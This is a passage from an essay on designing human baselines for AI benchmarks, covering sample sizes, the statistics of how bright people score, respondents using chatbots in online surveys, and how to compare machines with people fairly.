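Someone who answers 8 of 10 questions correctly has an estimated score of 80 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 49 to 94. With 80 of 100 correct, the interval narrows to about 71 to 87. The same calculation applies when estimating the share of people who can answer a particular question from 10 or 100 people's attempts, so the screening needs about 100 answers per question.

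Twenty questions per author are enough to compare authors. If the results on any two questions correlate at $r$, a person's scores on two sets of $k$ questions should correlate at

$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

In the normal model with a correlation of 0.2 between tendencies, $r$ is about 0.105, so scores on two sets of 20 questions should correlate at about 0.70. A much lower correlation would mean that the authors were testing different abilities and that no single score describes how a person does on viable questions.

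Among 800 people, about 190 should count as bright, with about 95 of them in the bonus group. Their average score would be accurate to within about 2 points. The effect of the bonus is harder to measure. If it matches the revised estimate from the incentive experiments, the bonus would raise the average score by only about 2 points, which a study of this size would have roughly an even chance of detecting. Adjusting for the reasoning test could raise that chance to about three in four, if the test predicts scores as well as figural reasoning predicted ARC scores.

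The small number of authors is the weakest part of the design. Even if bright people do well on all five sets, up to 45 percent of authors in general might write sets on which bright people don't do well, because the chance of drawing all five authors from the other 55 percent would still be about 5 percent ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). With ten authors, that upper limit would fall to 26 percent. A hundred questions already take each participant about three hours, so repeating the study with new authors would be better than lengthening it.

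### What would count against the assumption

The tester should decide before the study which results would refute the assumption. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous AI capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) similarly ask developers to report what would falsify their conclusions and whether they registered those conditions in advance.

The proxy assumption fails if bright, motivated people often score below the average success rate, or if they score far above it. It would be reasonable to require that at most a quarter of them score below the average on a new author's 20 questions, and that their average score be within 5 points of everyone's average.

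The normal model's predictions depend on how strongly the reasoning test correlates with ability on viable questions. The table shows its predictions for people one standard deviation above average on the test, assuming every question has a success rate of 80 percent and the tendencies correlate at 0.2.

| Correlation with the reasoning test | Average score | Share scoring below 80% on 20 questions |
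|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 37% |
| 0.3 | 84% | 27% |
| 0.63 | 88% | 15% |
| 1 | 93% | 1% |

The correlation between figural reasoning and ARC scores is 0.63, but the correlation for everyday questions may well be lower. At 0.63, bright people reliably beat the average, but the average is 8 points too low. At 0.3, the average is close, but too many bright people fall below it. The assumption would pass both tests only if the correlation were a little under 0.4.

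The assumption has this problem whatever limits the tester chooses. The more reliably bright people beat the average, the worse the average is as an estimate of their score. The study's most useful result would therefore be how far bright people score above the average, which later testers could add to their own averages.

If the true share is 15 percent, about 95 people are enough to apply the first limit of 25 percent, because the interval would run from about 9 to 24 percent. A true share of 27 percent would require a larger sample, because it would be hard to distinguish from 25 percent.

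### Respondents who ask a chatbot

When Jilk suggested Mechanical Turk in 2021, respondents had no ChatGPT to consult. Suppose that a share $a$ of the answers comes from AI, that the AI is right with probability $m$, and that people answering for themselves are right with probability $q$. The tester sees a success rate of

$$p=(1-a)\,q+a\,m$$

Suppose people get 80 percent of questions right and the AI gets 95 percent. If AI supplies one answer in a hundred, the success rate rises by only 0.15 percentage points. If it supplies 80 in a hundred, the rate rises to 92 percent, and the "human" average mostly reflects AI answers. A question that only 40 percent of people can answer would then appear to have a success rate of 84 percent and pass the screening.

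How much respondents' use of AI matters depends heavily on where they are recruited. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones in mid-2025 and recorded their keystrokes. They suspected fewer than 10 percent of respondents on the research platform Prolific of using AI for at least one written answer, but more than 80 percent on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm these suspicions, and the share of answers written by AI may be lower than the share of people who used it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that about 16 percent of 400 responses from one survey company looked machine-written, compared with less than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 other companies.

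Prolific funded that second study, but independent evidence also indicates that AI use on Prolific is low. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with 712,930 of their submissions on Prolific. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1 percent of the submissions. Although 68 percent of them had done so at least once, 5 percent accounted for 64 percent of the cases. The true rate of AI use may be higher, because most of the workers also used other AI services, and the researchers did not have those records.

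Researchers disagree about how serious a threat AI poses to online survey research. The political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that completes surveys by itself. He concluded that researchers can no longer safely assume that a coherent response comes from a human, according to his abstract in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that he overstates the case. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

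Workers used ChatGPT more often on better-paid submissions, which is the most worrying finding for a test of the proxy assumption. An online bonus might therefore lead people to use a chatbot rather than try harder, and the tester would mistake the result for an effect of motivation. Forbidding AI may not prevent this. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 submissions in which workers had used ChatGPT against explicit instructions, and researchers had approved and paid for all of them.

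The full set should therefore be given in a supervised room. ARC Prize showed with ARC-AGI-3 that this is feasible, and paid each person about $130 per session. At that rate, 800 people attending two sessions each would cost about $208,000, plus bonuses. A short online reasoning test beforehand could roughly halve the cost, because the tester could invite everyone who scored high but only some of the others. The tester would still use the supervised results to determine who counts as bright.

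Testers can still screen people online if they choose the platform carefully, record keystrokes and ask people not to use AI. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and suspected none of them of using it. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well because it lowered the quality of the data.

### Adding a machine to the study

A machine can take the same 100 questions once the human sessions are over. It should get the same page images, and neither the people nor the machine should have internet access. Jilk allowed people to use pencil and paper and gave the machine a digital equivalent. The tester should not change the model or its harness once the questions begin, and should let the model keep its earlier reasoning, since people remember theirs.

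Even with blind grading, graders may be able to guess which answers come from the machine. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI answers were longer and more detailed than the others. Limiting every answer to, say, 30 words would make the difference less obvious. Models can also answer the same question differently each time, so the tester should run the machine several times and report its average score, because reporting its best run would be unfair to people, who get one attempt.

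One set of 100 questions can't rank a machine precisely. If the machine scores 85 percent, the interval for its score on similar questions is about 77 to 91, which includes both the human average of 80 and the model's prediction of 88 for a bright person. Five sets from new authors would narrow the interval to about 82 to 88. Comparing the machine with people on the same questions helps somewhat, because a set that is unusually easy for people may also be easy for the machine.

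With complete scores for 800 people, the tester could also report what share of people the machine beats. Leelawat and Griffin (2026) did this in *Watson & Holmes* with detective stories from a board game, which are closer to Jilk's questions about characters' motives than coloured grids are. Players and models read the evidence in stages and answered open-ended questions. Over nine months of 2025, the models rose from the bottom quarter of the human group to about the top 5 percent. The researchers checked an automatic grader against human assessors, then used it to mark the answers. A similar grader could make Jilk's tests much cheaper.

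The tester could use the same data for a first check of measurement invariance, by comparing the questions the machine misses with those that people with the same total score tend to miss.

### What existing records could answer

The records of the ARC-AGI-2 study are public, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, and could supply one of the missing numbers, the correlation between a person's success on one puzzle and their success on another. The 407 participants attempted about 33 test grids each, which gives roughly 215,000 pairs of results from the same person. That should be enough to estimate the correlation, at least for this kind of puzzle, and the normal model could then use the estimate in place of 0.2.

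Researchers could also rank participants by their scores on half of their puzzles and see how the top scorers did on the other half. This would show whether strong solvers stay ahead, but not whether people who are bright by another measure do well, because the participants did not take a separate reasoning test. Individual scores would also be imprecise. If someone solved 22 of 33 grids, the 95 percent confidence interval for their solve rate would run from 50 to 80 percent.

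The published averages for ARC-AGI-2 are probably a little too high, because Chollet and colleagues used the same people's results to choose the puzzles and calculate the averages. If one person in five can solve a puzzle and ten people try it, its average success rate will be 28 percent in the cases where at least two of them succeed. For a puzzle that half of people can solve, the effect almost disappears. Splitting participants into a screening half and a testing half would remove the bias but leave only three or four attempts per grid, too few for good screening.

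The ARC-AGI-3 records are less useful for this purpose because the published plays are equivalent to only about 38 people's sessions. They are also of limited use for comparing people with machines. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Agents & Tool Use* notes that the foundation publishes game-by-game machine results only for the public games, and developers can tune their systems to those.

A much larger source is UK Biobank, a health study of British adults aged 40 to 69 when they joined. Romero and colleagues report that 168,415 participants took its 13-question multiple-choice reasoning test. Because everyone got the same questions, researchers could compare each question's success rate with people's scores and check how well the normal model predicts the spread. But the test had a two-minute limit, so many people may have missed the later questions only because they ran out of time.

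### How benchmarks compare machines with people now

Most benchmarks do not measure human performance. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. The reviewers' records contain 146 yes answers and 305 no answers on whether a paper presented a human baseline, so about a third of the papers had one. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The paper's detailed checklist for building better benchmarks does not include a human baseline.

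Existing human baselines are often weak. According to Romero and colleagues' summary, a 2025 review by Kevin Wei and colleagues found small or convenient samples, people and models taking different sets of questions, and missing estimates of uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report who the people were, how they were recruited and encouraged to perform, how they scored, and how their test differed from the machine's. They also ask developers who have no human baseline to explain why. These rules would make a bad comparison easier to spot, but they don't require developers to test the same person on every question.

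Romero and colleagues propose to rescale benchmarks to the whole world's population without testing more people. They start with questions whose success rate is known for some group. For example, 19 percent of the 15-year-olds in an international school test solved a problem about walking speed. They then describe the group to a language model and ask it what share of all humanity would succeed. The estimated share $p$ gives the question a level of difficulty:

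$$L=-\log_B p$$

With $B=10$, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2.

No one has tested a true sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues checked the method by having models predict a whole sample's success rates from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. On Condon and Revelle's questions, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 points on average, compared with about 7 points for the subgroup's own rates. On an international test of school mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The predictions on that test correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, whereas the subgroups' unadjusted rates correlated at about 0.83, so the models' adjustments seem to have made the estimates worse. The smaller errors on Condon and Revelle's questions may partly reflect memory, because the models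 may have seen the published success rates in training.

Rescaling could help testers who have only a narrow sample, such as students, but it would do little for Jilk's protocol. With $B=10$, all questions with success rates between 50 and 90 percent fall between levels 0.05 and 0.30, so the scale hardly distinguishes between viable questions. The world's population also includes young children and people with dementia, so its average is easier to match than that of the adults Jilk had in mind. The method also does not show how many of the questions one bright person can answer, because it estimates only how many people can answer each question.
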